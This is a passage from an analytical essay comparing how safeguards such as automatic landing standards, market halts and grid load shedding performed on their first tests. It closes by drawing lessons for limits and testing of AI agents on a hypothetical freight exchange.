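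There were warnings before the blackout, which ENTSO-E calls the first of its kind in Europe. *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025* (Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez) reports voltage instability in the preceding week. For years, Spain had required renewable plants to be able to control voltage, but according to EPRI (2025), a US research institute, the grid operator didn't plan to use this ability until late 2025. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that the operator had identified the gap and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. The designers of the emergency plans had long experience of falling frequency and none of a collapse from high voltage, though they had some evidence that one was possible. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had blamed high voltage for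 a blackout in North Macedonia.

### Automatic landing and the one-in-a-billion rule

Automatic landing came closer to being designed without incident data. British European Airways had suffered several accidents in poor visibility, according to the encyclopaedia article *Autoland*, so engineers knew how human pilots failed. But no airline had yet landed passengers automatically in fog, so engineers had no records of how automatic systems failed.

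According to Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10*, Britain's Air Registration Board required the risk of a fatal accident to be less than one in ten million automatic landings. Test flights couldn't confirm such a figure. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million landings without a fatal accident, but the first phase of VC10 trials included just over 150. Engineers therefore had to rely on analysis. If each of two independent autopilots fails once in 10,000 landings, and the second can take over from the first, both should fail on the same landing only once in 100 million.

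The VC10 had two autopilots with separate power supplies, and each disconnected if a monitor detected a discrepancy. When the first disconnected, the second was often slightly out of step, and the jolt of the changeover made it disconnect too. If this happened half the time, both would fail once in 20,000 landings instead of once in 100 million. Needless disconnections never became rare enough for landings in the thickest fog. In 1973 British Airways decided to remove the system, partly because its VC10 routes seldom needed it.

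The Hawker Siddeley Trident, which had three channels instead of two, did better. MiGFlug's *Hawker Siddeley Trident* dates its first automatic landing on a scheduled passenger flight to 10 June 1965 and its first blind landing to 4 November 1966. Engineers therefore had almost 17 months to learn from service before passengers depended on the system. The airline BOAC also asked its VC10 pilots to practise in good weather, when they could see the runway and take over. In the US, regulators had certified a system for low approaches and automatic landings by early 1965, according to *The Boeing/Bendix Automatic Landing System for the 707 Aircraft* (1965). The analysis still missed a side effect on the Trident. Inaccurate automatic landings often touched down hard, and the magazine Airways links them to metal fatigue discovered in the 1970s.

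The known failures since then have often involved something outside the autopilot. In 2011, a Boeing 777 landing automatically at Munich left the runway, without injuries, after a departing aircraft disturbed the radio signal the 777 was following. Controllers keep other aircraft away from the signal in fog, but the weather that day didn't require it. In 2009, a Turkish Airlines 737 crashed on its approach to Amsterdam, killing nine people, after a faulty altimeter made its automatic throttle cut power too early. The crew wasn't making an automatic landing, however. Such cases can't confirm that airlines have met the target, because there is no worldwide count of automatic landings, but they don't suggest that airlines have missed it by much.

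Most systems on large aircraft now have to meet a similar standard. Under the US rule 14 CFR 25.1309, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single fault. Official guidance interprets "extremely improbable" as about once in a billion flight hours. European guidance explains where the number comes from. Serious accidents used to occur about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them:

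10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The accident rate and the share of accidents caused by systems came from incident data, and the figure of 100 was an assumption. Analysis lets engineers assess failures that have never happened, but they used past accidents to decide how safe an aircraft should be.

The calculation also depends on how engineers classify a failure. Boeing misjudged how 737 MAX pilots would respond to a false nose-down push, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic. The rule's ban on single faults therefore didn't apply.

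### The cases compared

| Safeguard and test | Incident data the designers had | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt, 1997 | The 1987 crash | Stopped trading, probably without need |
| CME's five-second pause, 2010 | Unclear | Probably; prices recovered at once |
| China's market halt, 2016 | A turbulent year at home and halts abroad | No; it may have worsened the fall |
| US market-wide halt, 2020 | The 1987 and 2010 crashes and the 1997 halts | Stopped trading as planned; benefit uncertain |
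| Rule for pilots without radio contact | Earlier radio failures | In long use; no clear first test |
| Automatic landing, 1965–66 | Accidents by human pilots, but none by automatic systems | Yes on the Trident; the VC10 never qualified for thick fog |
| Pilots' expected response on the 737 MAX, 2018 | None with this system | No |
| Load shedding, continental Europe, 2006 | Decades of blackouts | Yes |
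| New settings for German solar panels, from 2012 | The 2006 grid split, which involved other generators | No crisis has tested them |
| Load shedding, Britain, 2019 | Decades of blackouts and a similar loss in 2008 | Yes, with less relief than planned |
| Train lock-out, Britain, 2019 | None with the new software | No; it stranded trains needlessly |
| Load shedding, Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Plenty on falling frequency, none on a collapse from high voltage | No |

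Load shedding worked against the kind of failure its designers knew but not against a new kind. Automatic landing succeeded even though its designers had no records of it failing, but airlines could introduce it gradually and use it every day. No safeguard in the table was designed without incident data and then clearly stopped a sudden crisis at the first attempt. CME's pause comes closest, but its designers may well have seen smaller chains of stop orders before.

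Twelve well-documented cases can't provide a success rate, partly because failures attract more attention. The final report on the Iberian blackout is 472 pages long, while a safeguard that prevents a blackout may produce only a line in a log. Suppose 100 safeguards face their first test and 80 work. If investigators write about every failure but only a tenth of the successes, the record will contain 20 failures and eight successes, an apparent success rate of 29%.

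Another bias makes the record look too good. Exchanges, airlines and grid operators have money, strict regulators and decades of practice, and their best-known safeguards are the ones that survived repeated correction. Others, such as the VC10's autopilots, are largely forgotten. A new industry should expect its first designs to do worse than these mature ones.

### Four critics of planning for the unknown

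The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly by trial and error. People can imagine far more dangers than will occur, so planners spend much of their money on the wrong ones. Their precautions also prevent small failures that would have taught people about the real dangers. Wildavsky therefore preferred resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens, except against dangers that people can predict well.

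Backup generators support Wildavsky's view. EBSCO's *Power Failure of 1965* notes that, after the 1965 blackout, the Federal Power Commission wanted hospitals to install them. In Britain in 2019, all four affected hospitals switched to backup power, whether load shedding or their own equipment had disconnected them. But trial and error helps only if someone acts on the errors. Spain had small failures in the weeks before its blackout, and the remedy was still waiting for approval. Automatic landing combined advance analysis, which set the standard, with trial and error in good weather, when errors did little harm.

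Safeguards can also cause accidents, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He considered some accidents inevitable in a system whose parts interact in complex ways and affect each other quickly. Every safeguard adds parts, and therefore more interactions that nobody has foreseen.

The grid cases support Perrow strongly. A backup relay began the 1965 blackout, a safety upgrade stranded the British trains, and in Spain the standard response to oscillations raised the voltage. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) quote the Iberian panel's description of "a perfect storm of multiple factors". But without load shedding in 2019, Britain's frequency would probably have kept falling and more power stations would have disconnected. Designers can also improve safety without adding parts. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kV, although some generators could disconnect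 at that voltage. The usual European limit of 420 kV would have left a margin of at least 15 kV.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called many plans for untried disasters "fantasy documents", written more to convince the public that someone is in control than to improve safety. Planners have no experience of such a disaster, so they treat it as a larger version of something familiar. For example, they assumed that people would leave the area around a damaged nuclear plant much as they leave before a storm. This criticism applies directly to anticipatory design, which also relies on analogy.

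The grid's plans were partly fantasy too. In *Statement by the President in Response to Federal Power Commission Report*, issued after the 1965 blackout, President Johnson looked forward to making widespread failures "not only improbable but impossible". Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) states that Spain's grid operator planned each day on the assumption that all power stations obeyed the voltage rules. Several didn't, and the rules set no financial penalty for this. A fantasy document never has to stop anyone from doing anything, but the landing standard kept the VC10 out of thick fog even though the plane's makers had spent years on the system. A plan for AI agents should likewise specify a test result that would keep an agent off the exchange.

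A further objection is that a system tuned to withstand the shocks its designers expect can become fragile to others. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), by the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle, showed this mathematically. In a simple example, a planner has 11 km of firebreaks for two forests, and the damage from each fire is inversely proportional to the length of firebreak in that forest. If fires are 100 times as common in the first forest, average damage is lowest with 10 km there and 1 km in the second. Compared with an equal split, this cuts average damage by 40% but makes each fire in the second forest 5.5 times as destructive. If fires turn out to be equally common in both forests, average damage is three times as high under the tuned plan as under the equal split.

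The Iberian emergency plans fit this description well. They met their requirements, but the requirements focused on falling frequency. If designers gave up tuning altogether, however, the common danger would do more harm, and that was the danger that struck in Britain. They can instead keep part of their budget for unexpected shocks. On the freight exchange, this could mean spare capacity, staff without fixed tasks and triggers that respond to different symptoms.

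### Which conditions carry over to AI agents

Load shedding works because engineers know how a power shortage affects frequency, so they can calculate before a crisis how much demand to cut. The result doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The effect of a market halt can't be calculated this way because traders respond to the halt itself, and exchanges have had to revise their thresholds repeatedly. Interactions between agents are partly predictable. The freight exchange can process 2,000 requests a minute whatever the agents think, so a limit can be calculated from its capacity. It is much harder to calculate how agents will react to an approaching halt. Even grids are becoming somewhat less predictable as software-controlled equipment replaces large spinning generators, since software, as Bialek notes, can fail in a way that physics cannot.

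Aviation and power grids also require participants to prove that their equipment meets common standards. This helps less if the tests miss a problem or nobody checks the equipment afterwards. Two of the three units at the Hornsea 1 wind farm had passed their tests before the farm failed during the British power cut of 9 August 2019. The manufacturer had already prepared a software update for a related problem that it expected at higher output. It had planned to install the update on 14 August, but engineers installed it the day after the failure. AI agents have no comparable certificate, so an exchange would have to set its own entrance test and keep repeating it.

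A common authority can make rival companies accept the same safeguard, though setting one up may take decades. In 1965 the Federal Power Commission was not specifically responsible for the reliability of electricity supply, and could only encourage utilities to connect their grids. In October 2011, its successor's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding and Load Shedding Plans Reliability Standards* (FERC, 2011) proposed approving common standards for load shedding. Authority can also break down during a crisis. In 2019, two of Britain's local network companies reconnected customers before the national operator had told them to, which Ofgem said could have jeopardised the recovery. The freight exchange can write a similar authority into its contracts, but agents that meet on the open internet have nobody with whom to agree on an authority.

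Slow change may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Airlines could spend more than a year landing Tridents automatically before they relied on the system in fog, and the aircraft stayed much the same during that time. Grids change over decades, but Britain's load shedding still lost much of its effect as small generators spread, and Spain's voltage rules didn't keep up with solar power. A company can replace the model behind all its agents in an afternoon. If the ten freight companies each changed models four times a year on different dates, the mix of agents on the exchange would change about every nine days, and quarterly drills would miss most of the combinations. The exchange could slow the change by accepting new models only on four fixed dates a year, each just before a drill, with an exception for urgent security repairs.
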